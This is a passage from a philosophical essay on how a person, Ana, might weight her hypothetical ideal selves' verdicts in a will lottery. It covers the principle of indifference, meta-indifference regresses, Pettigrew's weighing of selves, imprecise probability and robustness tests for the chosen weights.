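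It also helps with Ana's five advisors. The teacher's views explain why the three pupils agree, so the teacher is more basic than the pupils. If Ana counts schools of thought instead of people, F gets 1/3 instead of 3/5. But something also explains the teacher's views, and perhaps those of the two independent advisors, so Ana needs to know where to stop. If she traces everyone back to the same famous essay, she has only one option left.

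The order of explanation is less helpful for the length of her reflection. If she works through a fixed programme at her own speed, her pace explains how long she takes, and F gets 91%. If she sets a deadline and adjusts her pace to meet it, the length explains the pace, and F gets 9%. But the years of reflection are imaginary, so neither case is already true of her. Whichever quantity her spinner picks will be basic because the spinner picks it, so she can't use the order of explanation to decide which spinner to build.

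In *Principles of Indifference* (2019), Benjamin Eva replaces numerical probabilities with comparisons such as "more confident in this than in that". He considers two versions of the principle of indifference. In the first, a person with no relevant evidence must be equally confident in the options, which he argues leads to irrational states of mind. In the second, she makes no comparison between them. He defends this version as consistent, provided we drop the common assumption that a rational person must be able to compare any two propositions.

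Ana can apply Eva's principle consistently to advisors, schools of thought, years and pace, because it leaves the options uncompared and so never assigns them probabilities that could conflict. For the same reason, she can't get a lottery from it. Giving her sister a 1/3 chance would mean treating the sister and the economist as equals, which is more than declining to compare them.

The table collects what each rule would need from Ana and what she would get from it.

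| Rule | What Ana has to supply | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| symmetry under relabelling | considerations that are interchangeable | none from symmetry alone, because hers are not |
| symmetry under a change of time unit | limits on the length | 50% for 1 to 100 years, 33% for 1 to 1,000 |
| maximum entropy, finite list | the list, and any constraints | 33% for three advisors, 50% for relatives and outsiders |
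| maximum entropy, continuum | a base measure, and any constraints | 9%, 50% or 91% with time, its logarithm or pace as the base |
| Jeffreys prior | a statistical model | none from her fixed verdicts; 24%, 46% or 50% from three invented models |
| reference prior for advisors | the data to learn from | 50% if the data are her verdicts |
| simplicity | a language for descriptions | 80% or 6% for three advisors |
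| lowest worst-case inaccuracy | a list, and a fact about which option is right | 33% for three advisors, 50% for relatives and outsiders |
| indifference over what is explanatorily basic | an order of explanation | 9% if length explains pace, 91% if pace explains length |
| comparative indifference | options she has no reason to compare | none |

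## Randomizing over the distributions themselves

Since no rule determines a single distribution for Ana, she could treat the distributions as she treated her advisors and draw one at random. She has three obvious candidates for the length of her reflection. Her family (F) has a probability of 1/11 if the distribution is uniform over time, 1/2 if it is uniform over the logarithm of time, and 10/11 if it is uniform over her pace. She could build a spinner for each, roll a die to choose a spinner, and then spin it. F's overall probability would be (1/11 + 1/2 + 10/11)/3 = 1/2.

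The result depends on which spinners she builds, even though this looks like a fair compromise. If she adds a fourth spinner, on which the share of her life spent reflecting is uniformly distributed, that spinner gives F a probability of 2/11. If all four spinners are then equally likely to be used, F's overall probability falls to 42%.

### Shackel's principle

Shackel calls this kind of averaging *meta-indifference*. If we have a set of probability distributions and no reason to discriminate between them, we treat them as equally probable. The probability of an event is then the mean of the probabilities they give it.

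Shackel uses the principle against Marinoff's attempt to split Bertrand's question about a random chord into several questions. He thinks we can average over the ways of choosing a chord, just as we can average the weights of people called Fred even if there is no such thing as Fred in general.

A mean is easy to calculate for three or four spinners, but there are infinitely many distributions over chords. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that the principle of indifference is consistent with a random chord having any probability from 0 to 1 of being longer than the triangle's side. To take a mean over infinitely many distributions, we need a measure on them, just as we needed one on the chords.

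Shackel thinks we can always construct such a measure. Standard mathematical definitions of the distance between two functions might help, for example. Meta-indifference therefore always assigns some probability to a longer chord. But that probability is never unique, because the set of distributions is as abstract as the set of chords and has no natural measure either. We can make its members equally probable in infinitely many ways, some of which contradict each other. Averaging over those ways would require another measure, and so on. Shackel concludes that the regress is vicious.

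He also concludes that Marinoff's approach must fail, because meta-indifference always gives an answer to the general question. This seems too quick, since if the mean depends on a measure that nobody has specified, Marinoff can reply that "the average over all methods" is another question Bertrand left incomplete.

Shackel allows that other kinds of meta-indifference may escape his argument. He sees a hint of one in Jaynes's proposal to apply indifference to problems instead of events, but points out that Jaynes still used it to decide which events to treat as equally probable. He also doubts that any kind could help with the chord problem unless it required indifference between probability distributions.

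### A second draw for Ana

The difficulty is easy to see in the family of distributions that make the *k*-th power of time uniform, where F has a probability of 1/(1 + 10^*k*). Suppose Ana draws *k* uniformly from *a* to *b* and then draws a length from the resulting distribution. F's overall probability is

(1/(*b* − *a*)) ∫ₐᵇ d*k*/(1 + 10^*k*).

Since 1/(1 + 10^*k*) equals 1 − 10^*k*/(1 + 10^*k*), its integral is *k* − log₁₀(1 + 10^*k*). The mean is therefore

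1 − (log₁₀(1 + 10^*b*) − log₁₀(1 + 10^*a*))/(*b* − *a*).

If *k* runs from −1 to 1, the difference between the logarithms is log₁₀(11/1.1) = 1, and F gets 1 − 1/2 = 50%. If *k* runs from 0 to 1, the difference is log₁₀(11/2) ≈ 0.74, and F gets about 26%.

The first range includes pace, the logarithm and time, while the second leaves out pace. Ana might prefer the first because it is balanced around zero, but she could also include *k* = 2, which makes the square of time uniform. A range from −1 to 2 gives F a probability of 35%. *k* has no upper or lower limit, and as she moves the ends of the range further out, F's probability approaches the fraction of the range that lies below zero, which she can make whatever she likes.

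The result also depends on describing the distributions by *k*. She could instead describe the same distributions by the odds against F (10^*k* to 1), the odds on F (10^(−*k*) to 1), or the probability of F.

| What is uniform at the second level | *k* from −1 to 1 | *k* from 0 to 1 | *k* from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 50% | 26% | 35% |
| odds against F | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| odds on F | 77% | 34% | 76% |
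| probability of F | 50% | 30% | 46% |

This is the wine and water puzzle again, with odds in place of ratios of liquids. Inverting the odds changes F from 23% to 77%, even though Ana is drawing from the same set of distributions.

The second draw also leaves her with the original problem. Choosing a spinner at random and then spinning it gives each set of lengths a single overall probability, so she could get the same chances by marking one spinner to match. Anyone who objects to her choosing that spinner directly can raise the same objection to her choosing it in two stages.

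### An argument that the regress stops

In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), Sassoli de Bianchi replies that we don't need to agree on a second-level distribution, because all the suitable ones have the same mean. His argument develops one he made with Diederik Aerts in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014). They divided the range of a quantity into equal pieces and considered every distribution that is uniform over some of the pieces and zero elsewhere. With two pieces there are three such distributions: one on the left piece, one on the right, and one spread over both. Their mean gives each piece a probability of 1/2, and the mean is likewise uniform for any number of pieces.

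Shackel objected in his 2024 book that these distributions are a special selection. Sassoli de Bianchi now argues that the selection doesn't matter, provided that the second-level draw treats pieces of equal length alike. For example, if we cut Ana's 99-year range into eleven nine-year pieces, F covers exactly one of them, from 1 to 10 years. If she draws a distribution that puts 70% on one piece and 30% on another, and every way of placing these percentages is equally likely, F's piece gets the 70% one time in eleven and the 30% one time in eleven. Its mean probability is therefore 0.7/11 + 0.3/11 = 1/11. Any other set of percentages gives the same result, because they always add up to 100% and each is equally likely to land on F's piece.

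So everyone who accepts this symmetry gets 9% for F, whatever else they disagree about. But the symmetry applies to pieces equal in years. The same argument gives F 50% if the pieces are equal in the logarithm of years, and 91% if they are equal in pace.

Sassoli de Bianchi accepts this and proves that it is unavoidable. Suppose we require a distribution to stay the same under every rearrangement, including those that stretch some pieces and compress others. To stay the same when equal pieces are rearranged, it must be uniform, so half the probability lies in the left half of the range. If we then squeeze the left half into a quarter of the range, that quarter contains half the probability, and the distribution is no longer uniform. So we can't use averaging to decide which pieces count as equal.

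For chords, he thinks we can choose the measure by looking at what object is thrown. If it is a stick, symmetries like those Jaynes used single out one measure, and the answer is 1/2. (He says that averaging 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 to get 13/36, as Shackel does, describes a different experiment, in which someone first picks what to throw.) This is a reasonable way to study sticks, but no similar physical process picks how long Ana reflects.

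*Are quantum measurements universal?* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) shows that if the symmetry holds at every scale and none of the distributions gives an exact value a positive probability, the second-level draw is certain to pick the uniform distribution. Ana would then get the same distribution over years every time, so the second-level draw would accomplish nothing. For the draw to matter, she would have to include distributions that give a positive probability to an exact value, such as exactly seven years.

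### Could the regress be harmless?

A regress needn't be vicious if the disagreement gets smaller at each level. The answers in the table's first column range from 23% to 77%, which is still wide, but the distributions Ana is averaging over give F anything from 9% to 91%. If further averaging kept narrowing the range, she could stop once the remaining disagreement was too small to matter. Neither Shackel nor Sassoli de Bianchi considers this possibility, and the derivation below isn't theirs.

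The *overlap* of two distributions is the probability they assign in common. For a finite list, it is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each candidate. Suppose one person assigns probability 1/2 each to time and the logarithm, and another assigns 1/2 each to the logarithm and pace. They have only the logarithm in common, so their overlap is 1/2. Their means for F are about 30% and 70% respectively. These means differ by 41 percentage points, half of the 82 points between time and pace.

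More generally, if two distributions over the candidates have an overlap of *s*, their mean probabilities for F differ by at most (1 − *s*)(*H* − *L*), where *H* and *L* are the highest and lowest probabilities that any candidate gives F. The overlapping part adds the same amount to both means. The rest of each distribution has a total probability of 1 − *s*, so it adds between (1 − *s*)*L* and (1 − *s*)*H* to that distribution's mean.

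If any two admissible distributions at the same level overlap by at least ε, then *s* is at least ε, and averaging multiplies the spread of possible answers by at most 1 − ε. The distributions at each level are the candidates for the next, so we can repeat the argument. After *n* levels, the spread is at most (1 − ε)^*n* times the original. When ε is 1/2, a spread of 82 points shrinks to at most 41, then about 20, then about 10. A mean can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so each range is inside the previous one, and the ranges converge to a single probability.

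This seems a real reply to the claim that any such regress must be vicious, since Ana wouldn't need to choose a distribution at the top level. But it works only if ε is above zero, and that needs justifying. Suppose Ana may give all her confidence to a single candidate. Then one admissible distribution puts all its weight on time and another puts all its weight on pace. The two don't overlap, and they still give 9% and 91%. If she may do the same at every level, the spread never shrinks.

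She might exclude such distributions because nobody has a good enough reason to be certain. This seems sensible, but it doesn't determine how large ε should be. For *k* from −1 to 1, making the odds against F uniform is as natural as making the odds on F uniform, but the two resulting distributions overlap by only about 18%. If the overlap is the same at every level, it could take eleven levels to reduce the spread to under 10 points. If *k* is instead uniform from −1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, the two distributions don't overlap, and F gets 74% or 26%.

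The overlap also mustn't shrink too quickly. If ε is 1/2 in the first round of averaging and halves each round after that, the product of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on is about 0.29, so the argument can't guarantee a spread below about 24 points, however many levels she adds.

Even when the answers do converge, the result depends on what was admissible. Suppose every admissible distribution must give at least half its probability to one favoured candidate. At higher levels, it must give at least half to the distribution that is certain of that candidate. Any two such distributions overlap by at least 1/2, so the spread shrinks at the same rate whichever candidate is favoured:

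| Favoured candidate | Range for F after one level | After two | After three | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 9% to 50% | 9% to 30% | 9% to 19% | 9% |
| logarithm | 30% to 70% | 40% to 60% | 45% to 55% | 50% |
| pace | 50% to 91% | 70% to 91% | 81% to 91% | 91% |

Someone who accepts the top row could reach 9% through a process that seems open-minded, because every candidate can get some weight and nobody insists on a particular distribution. The process leads to 9% because the rules about what is admissible favour time from the start. Those earlier choices may not be neutral even if the process converges and the remaining choices no longer matter much.

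### Choosing a procedure with a procedure

A similar regress arises for idealization procedures. If Ana can't decide how to idealize her values, she could ask which procedure she would choose if she were idealized. But she would have to be idealized by some procedure, and she doesn't know which one to choose.

Ana could require that the person who comes out of a procedure would choose it again. This requirement is too easy to satisfy. A swindler who persuades Ana to leave him everything could also persuade her that talking to him was the best way to discover her values. Whether she talked to her sister, the economist or the philosopher, she might end up equally convinced that she had asked the right person.

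Another approach is to have more reflection check each step. But that reflection could also go wrong, so it seems to need its own check. If someone proposes a thousand years of thought by ten copies of Ana, it is hard to say why it shouldn't be two thousand years or twenty copies. For a practical decision, Ana can stop when more checking isn't worth the trouble. But an idealizing subjectivist who wants the procedure to make things valuable has to specify where it ends, and can't defend that stopping point as accurate enough.

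Ana could avoid some of this by starting with small changes she already trusts, such as getting some sleep, correcting a mistake about the size of her estate, and taking a month to decide instead of an afternoon. After each change, she could use her improved judgment to choose the next. This is probably good advice, but she will run out of uncontroversial improvements. She will then have to choose among groups of ideal selves, ways of consulting them, and ways of choosing how to consult them, and each choice could change the advice she gets.

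The overlap argument suggests one solution. Suppose each of the three selves proposes a weight for each advisor. The self who talked to Ana's sister gives the sister 60% and the other two advisors 20% each. The selves who talked to the economist and the philosopher both give the sister 10% and the other two 45% each. Ana can average these proposals using some initial weights, use the result as her new weights, and repeat. If the sister has weight *w* in one round, she has 0.6*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) in the next.

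| Initial weight on the sister | After one round | After two | After three | Eventual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 33% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| 0% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 20% |

The initial weights stop mattering because the proposals overlap by at least half. This overlap comes from what Ana's ideal selves would say, so it has a better claim to affect her will than one a theorist stipulates. But if each self gave all the weight to the advisor who produced her, F would keep whatever probability Ana started with.

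A mixture of modest and dogmatic selves causes a worse problem. Suppose the swindler is also on the list, and the self he produces gives him 100%. The other three selves each give him 1%, because they can't quite rule out that he is right, and scale down their other weights to make room. Even if he starts with no weight, he has 1% after one round and about 63% after a hundred. His weight approaches 100% whatever weights Ana starts with, because the self he produces is the only one that gives no weight to anyone else. To prevent this, Ana has to decide before the averaging begins to keep him off the list or limit how much a self can favour her own advisor.

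## Setting the weights openly and testing them

If no rule or average gives a neutral distribution, somebody has to choose one. Ana is the obvious person to do it, since the money is hers and the lottery should reflect her values. She can set the weights and give her reasons, use several distributions at once, or settle the weights before anyone knows who will gain from them. In each case, she can then check how much her choices affect her family's chances.

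### Trusting one ideal self

On the *trusteeship solution*, a person's actual self decides which of her ideal selves to trust. If Ana could meet all her ideal selves, each with a coherent view of how she should live, she would choose one to trust. On this view, she should do what that self would want her to do. The name comes from political representation, where a delegate follows the voters' instructions, while a trustee uses her own judgment about what is good for them. The self Ana chooses is a trustee, so it can overrule what Ana now wants to do with her estate.

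Critics can object that this only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. Theorists idealize people because actual people are ill-informed and inconsistent. If Ana is too confused to decide about her will, it seems odd to let her choose which version of herself decides for her.

A defender can reply that idealizing is meant to correct ignorance and bad reasoning, not to guarantee a single answer. Every self Ana meets is fully informed and coherent, so none of them would drink the petrol. It is hard to see who has a better claim than Ana to choose among them.

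This answers the worry about ignorance well, but the trusteeship solution works only if there is a fact about which self Ana would choose. She might be as torn between her ideal selves as she is between her family (F) and strangers (S), in which case the solution would not help her decide. Her choice might also depend on which self she met first, just as people's ratings of the runaway-train cases depended on which case they read first. She would then need a rule for the order in which she meets them, and she has already had trouble finding such a rule for letters, arguments and a visit.

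Another worry is that if Ana is free to choose any ideal self, she might also be free to switch whenever she likes. Suppose she trusts the self she would reach with her sister's help and promises her daughter the house, then a week later starts following the self she would reach with the economist. She could have followed that self last week, but all her ideal selves now start from an Ana who has made a promise, so whichever one she follows has to take the promise into account.

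People already do something similar when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they wouldn't like the person they would have to become to succeed in it. They usually don't trust one model completely, and Ana doesn't have to either. She could divide her trust among the selves she would reach with her sister (50%), the economist (30%) and the philosopher (20%). If she held a draw with those chances, F would get 50%. This goes beyond the trusteeship solution, but it gives the probabilities a clear meaning, as measures of how much Ana trusts each self.

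### Choosing without a standard

An existentialist version of idealizing subjectivism gives Ana's choice a larger role. Besides choosing among her ideal selves, she decides what counts as idealizing her and how much authority the result has.

One argument for this starts from the simple theory that Ana should do whatever she would do if she had full information. Suppose she gets the information and asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do in her present situation, which is what she is trying to decide. She can't settle the question by predicting her own answer, so at some point she has to choose without copying a better-informed self.

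Her ideal selves can still advise her. If hardly any of them would approve of some plan, that is a good reason to drop it, even if they disagree about everything else. She can also still make ordinary mistakes, such as leaving money to a charity that closed years ago. But no ideal self has authority over her, so even if every procedure led to the same self, she could find that self cruel and refuse to follow it.

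If Ana's choice makes the weights right, it is hard to explain how she could set them badly. She could give F 90% on Monday and 10% on Tuesday and be right both times. It may help that she cares which weights she chooses and can say why, but a person can care a great deal about a choice and still have no reason that favours it over the alternatives.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives more practical help with setting the weights. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, with her present self making decisions for all of them. She uses her present beliefs about what will happen, but values each outcome by a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value it.

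In one of his examples, Aneri can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value the police career at 2. If she joins the police, though, her values will change to suit the job, and her future self will value it at 18. Her values won't change if she works in conservation, and all three selves value that career at 6. If her future self has a weight of α when she considers the police, that career scores

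2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α.

Joining the police scores more than 6, the score for working in conservation, only if her future self's weight, α, is more than 1/4. With equal weights of 1/3, she should join the police, by 7⅓ to 6. If she lowers her future self's weight to 1/5, she should work in conservation, by 6 to 5.2.

Pettigrew denies that reason requires equal weights. People may have little in common with their selves of decades ago or decades ahead, and a decision that counts those selves equally might not feel like their own. Equal weights can also favour adapting to bad circumstances. Suppose a woman can work to make an oppressive society slightly better, which her past, present and future selves would each value at 6. Or she can learn to approve of the society as it is, which her past and present selves each value at 2 and her future self would value at 18. As with Aneri, whose numbers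 were the same, the second option has the higher total, 22 against 18, so with equal weights she should learn to approve of the oppression.

He thinks there are very few rational constraints on the weights. Instead, he suggests giving more weight to selves with a closer connection to the present one. A past self might have made sacrifices that the present self benefits from. Other selves might share many of her memories and beliefs, or many of her values. (Only values that bear on the decision matter here. Ana needn't care whether a future self would approve of something that she is certain won't happen.)

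Pettigrew weights selves who have lived or will live, but Ana's ideal selves are hypothetical, so none of them has made sacrifices for her. A younger Ana may have done so by working nights for years to keep her children housed, and Ana could reasonably give some weight to what that younger self wanted for the family. The idea of shared values is easier to apply to ideal selves, but it doesn't answer Horne's objection that the closest ideal self is no more truly Ana than the others.

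Suppose we measure how much someone favours F over S on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana hasn't decided, but leans slightly towards her family, at 0.6. The selves she would reach with her sister, the economist and the philosopher are at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so their distances *d* from Ana are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If she turns these distances into chances, F's probability is the chance given to the self she would reach with her sister.

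| Weight proportional to | Sister | Economist | Philosopher | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *d* | 39% | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| 1/*d* | 43% | 32% | 26% | 43% |
| 1/*d*² | 52% | 29% | 19% | 52% |

All three formulas give closer selves more weight, as Pettigrew recommends, but only the last gives F a majority. So Ana can have a good reason to favour some selves and still have a lot of freedom in choosing how much to favour them.

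Weights that favour the present self also change as the person changes, which can cost her money. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who in the morning prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* but by the afternoon prefers one for *In the Heights*. He pays for the *Hamilton* ticket, then pays again to swap it for the *In the Heights* ticket, which he could have had free that morning. Similarly, Ana could pay her lawyer to change her will each week and finish with the will she started with.

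Pettigrew doesn't think this shows that changing preferences are irrational. If the man had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have avoided this loss. But if nobody had offered him a swap in the afternoon, that steady preference would have left him with the worse ticket by the standards he actually had in the morning. No set of preferences does better in every situation. Pettigrew seems right, but Ana can die only once, so she has a practical reason to stop revising her weights at some point.

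### Keeping a range

Ana may not want to choose a single distribution. She could keep three distributions over the length of her reflection (uniform in time, in the logarithm of time, and in pace) and report that F has a probability between 9% and 91%.

*Imprecise probability* represents a person's uncertainty with a set of distributions instead of one. She is more confident in one thing than another only if every distribution in the set makes the first more probable. As Pettigrew points out, many of us are neither more nor less confident that Germany will have left the European Union by 2040 than that France will, and we aren't equally confident either. A set can represent this because its distributions can disagree about which exit is more probable, whereas a single distribution has to rank the two or make them equal.

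A range of distributions is appealing because our beliefs needn't be more precise than our evidence. It also shows other people how much depends on the choice of distribution. Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. Suppose Ana's verdict changed from F to S after sixty years instead of ten. F would then get 60% with uniform time, 89% with a uniform logarithm and 99% with uniform pace. It would win a majority vote under all three, so Ana wouldn't have to choose between them. If she averaged the verdicts, her family would get at least $179,000 of the $300,000.

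The range is much less useful with the actual change at ten years. It also depends on which distributions she includes. If she adds the ones that make the square of time and the square of pace uniform, the range widens to between 1% and 99%.

Adam Elga raised a well-known objection in 2010, which we can adapt to Ana. Suppose her lawyer has spun one of the three spinners, but hasn't told her which one or what length it picked. Someone offers her a bet that pays $15 if the length leads to F and costs her $10 if it leads to S. Then he offers her the opposite bet, which pays $15 for S and costs her $10 for F. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5.

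Someone with a single probability for F would accept at least one of these bets, because the first has a positive expected value if that probability is above 40% and the second does if it is below 60%. For Ana, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$7.73 to $12.73 across the distributions in her set. Under a permissive rule that Pettigrew describes, she may choose any option that is best according to at least one of those distributions. She may therefore refuse both bets and miss a guaranteed gain. The same rule allows her to leave her estate to either side, so it hardly helps her decide.

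One reply is that Ana should judge the bets as a package if she knows both are coming. Every distribution in her set rates taking both above refusing both, so she shouldn't refuse both. If the second offer surprises her after she has refused the first, the certain $5 is no longer available, and refusing again is less clearly a mistake. She could also use Pettigrew's argument about the theatre tickets. Someone who gives F exactly 50% would do better in this case, but if he were offered only the first bet, he would take it and might lose $10.

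Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 essay *Should You Go with Your Best Guess?* defends imprecise probabilities because a best guess can be arbitrary when nothing singles out one number, a reason close to Ana's. This seems a strong reason for her not to claim more precision than she has, but it doesn't show her what to do when the distributions disagree and she has to sign a will.

Another objection is that evidence may be unable to change an imprecise belief. Suppose again that exactly one advisor is a good guide to an independent truth. Ana's sister was right about an earlier decision and the other two advisors were wrong, a pattern that is nine times as likely if her sister is the good guide. If Ana gave her sister a probability of *p* before, Bayes's rule raises it to 9*p*/(1 + 8*p*). If her set contains every value of *p* between 0 and 1, each value rises, but the new values still cover everything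 between 0 and 1, because each value in that range is what some lower value rises to. For example, a starting value of about 0.1% rises to 1%. Ten more successes like this one wouldn't change the range either.

Ana could fix this by excluding extreme values:

| Range before | Range after her sister's success |
|---|---|
| everything between 0% and 100% | everything between 0% and 100% |
| 5% to 95% | 32% to 99% |
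| 10% to 90% | 50% to 99% |

The evidence now matters, but so do the limits, and Ana had no evidence for starting at 10% instead of 5%. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that the problem is much more general than philosophers had realized. He also thinks it is hard to avoid without giving up the idea that made imprecise probabilities attractive, that probabilities should be no more precise than the evidence.

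This objection is less serious for Ana if idealization is constitutive, because she then expects no evidence about which advisor is right. But she still has to decide which distributions are reasonable enough to include.

Ana also can't hold a draw with a range, because a draw needs an exact probability. If she asked her lawyer to fill a bag with a hundred red and white balls and keep the proportions secret, she might have no exact degree of belief that she would draw red, but the lawyer would still have chosen an exact number of red balls. Taking the midpoint of the range doesn't avoid the choice either. The midpoint between 9% and 91% is 50%, but if she leaves out pace, the range is 9% to 50% and the midpoint falls to about 30%.

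### Choosing before anyone knows who gains

People may object less to Ana's weights lacking a complete justification than to someone choosing them to get a particular result. A choice is *arbitrary* if no reason favours it over its rivals, and *partial* if someone made it to favour an outcome or a person. Tossing a fair coin to pick a distribution would be arbitrary but not partial. If Ana's daughter looked for an argument for using pace only after seeing that pace gives F 91%, her choice is partial, even if she found a respectable argument, such as that pace explains how long reflection takes.

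Medical researchers guard against this by committing to a method of analysis before they see a trial's results. Ana's daughter and the charity could similarly agree on a distribution before anyone works out the verdicts. Suppose they know that Ana's verdict changes at ten years, but not in which direction, and consider both directions equally likely.

| What is uniform | Chance of F if short reflection favours F | Chance of F if short reflection favours S | Average |
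|---|---|---|---|
| time | 9% | 91% | 50% |
| logarithm of time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pace | 91% | 9% | 50% |

If a distribution gives short reflection a probability of *p*, F gets either *p* or 1 − *p*, and these average to 1/2 whatever *p* is. So neither side can expect to gain by arguing for one distribution over another.

The choice is still just as arbitrary, because the agreement gave the parties no reason to think that time or pace was a better measure of idealization. Once the verdicts are known to favour F for short reflection, the family will have a 9% chance if the parties agreed on time and a 91% chance if they agreed on pace. The logarithm guarantees both sides 50%, which might make it look like a fair compromise, but it does so only because the verdict changes at ten years. If the verdict changed at 50.5 years, uniform time would give both sides 50% instead.

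The parties also have to be ignorant of who will gain. If both think there is an 80% chance that short reflection favours the family, F's expected chance is about 75% with pace and 25% with time. Ana's daughter would then argue for pace and the charity for time. Real relatives and charities can often guess which side short reflection favours.

Ana can no longer choose the weights without knowing the verdicts, because she has seen the table. She could let someone who hasn't seen it choose, and remove the names and other clues from the description. But those clues may help that person choose well. Someone who doesn't know that an advisor is Ana's sister can't favour the family by giving that advisor extra weight, but also can't consider how well the advisor knows Ana.

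### Six tests for a lottery

However Ana arrives at her weights, she can test how much they depend on choices she can't fully defend. She should first decide how large a change would trouble her. She might pick ten percentage points, which would move $30,000 if she averaged the verdicts.

The tests in the table cover questions ranging from how she describes her options to who is eligible. Each uses a version of her lottery that we have already worked through.

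| Test | Change | F before | F after | What a failure shows | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split an option | divide the letters into her husband's and her children's | 33% | 50% | the chances depend on how she lists her considerations | keep the letters in a block, or divide one weight between them |
| Merge duplicates | count three pupils of one teacher as one school | 60% | 33% | the chances depend on what counts as a separate advisor | give weight to schools first, or discount similar advisors |
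| Change the parametrization | make the logarithm of time uniform instead of time | 9% | 50% | equal steps in one quantity are unequal steps in the other | argue that one quantity tracks idealization better, or report both results |
| Move the cut-off | raise the limit from 100 to 1,000 years, with the logarithm uniform | 50% | 33% | the limit matters as well as the distribution | give a reason for the limit, or show results for several limits |
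| Change the drawing mechanism | choose each step at random instead of a whole order, when the arguments must follow the letters | 67% | 50% | "uniform" can describe different draws | choose the draw that suits how order affects her |
| Widen the eligible set | draw from all living adults instead of moral philosophers | 25% | 70% | the result depends on who is eligible | justify the boundary without using the verdicts |

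Every change is larger than ten points, so Ana's lotteries fail all six tests, but some failures are worse than others. Splitting the letters changes neither the words she reads nor her values, so it is hard to justify a different chance for her family. Widening the eligible set brings in people with different opinions, so the result probably should be able to change. If she adds her doctor because he knows her well, it is fine for his advice to affect the outcome, as long as she would have added him whichever side he favoured.

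Splitting options can cause trouble for more elaborate theories too. In an earlier draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) notes that his solution is not guaranteed to be *partition invariant*, so describing the same decision in finer detail can change what he recommends.

How much a failure matters also depends on how Ana uses the weights. In a majority vote, merging the pupils and widening the eligible set both reverse the result, while the other four changes create or break a tie. If she averages the verdicts, each change moves between $50,000 and $135,000. If she uses a random number to choose a verdict, the same number would pick the same side more than half the time before and after even the largest change, from 25% to 70%. She therefore has to compare the probabilities, because she could miss a serious problem by comparing only the results of one draw.

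After repairing one failure, she should run the other tests again. Suppose her repair is to give each of the three schools of thought a third of the weight. Adding five more pupils of the same teacher would then leave F at 33%, but someone could still raise it to 60% by adding two new schools that favour F.

She should also try combining changes. With the logarithm uniform between 1 and 100 years, F gets 50%. Raising only the upper limit, to 200 years, lowers F's share to 43%, and raising only the lower limit, to 2 years, lowers it to 41%. Both results are within ten points of the original. But if she makes both changes, F's share falls to 35%, and the lottery fails.

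Finally, a lottery can pass every test and still be unfair to Ana's ideal selves. If she ignored all her advisors and gave F 100% every time, nothing in the table could change the result. The tests can only detect weights that depend on questionable details.

### What Ana should write down

A written record lets other people check these choices and makes it harder for Ana or anyone else to adjust them later. She should start by stating what the probabilities stand for, because readers will judge a degree of belief by the evidence for it and a chance by whether it is fair. Then she should list the eligible advisors, orders or lengths, along with the serious candidates she left out and her reasons. She should also explain what she counted as one option, which quantity she used for any condition that varies by degree, and where she set its limits.

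The weights need reasons too, even if the reason is only that she trusts one self more than another. Where she has no reason, she should admit it. "I used the logarithm because ten years seemed a reasonable middle point" is a weak justification, but her family can at least see it and argue with it. She should also report the results under the alternatives she rejected, so that nobody mistakes 50% for the only answer she could have reached.

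To deal with partiality, the record should include who chose the weights and when, what they already knew about the verdicts, and whether they had anything to gain. For example, the charity is entitled to know if her daughter suggested using pace.

Ana needs to set the rules for the draw in advance. Suppose F has a probability of 1/3, and she allows herself one more draw if the first favours the strangers. Her family's chance rises to 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or 5/9. With two extra draws it is 19/27, or about 70%, which is more than double the probability she could have spent months defending. The record should therefore state the number of draws, the device, the witness, and the only grounds for starting again, which could include an error in the arithmetic or proof that an advisor lied to her, but not disappointment with the result.
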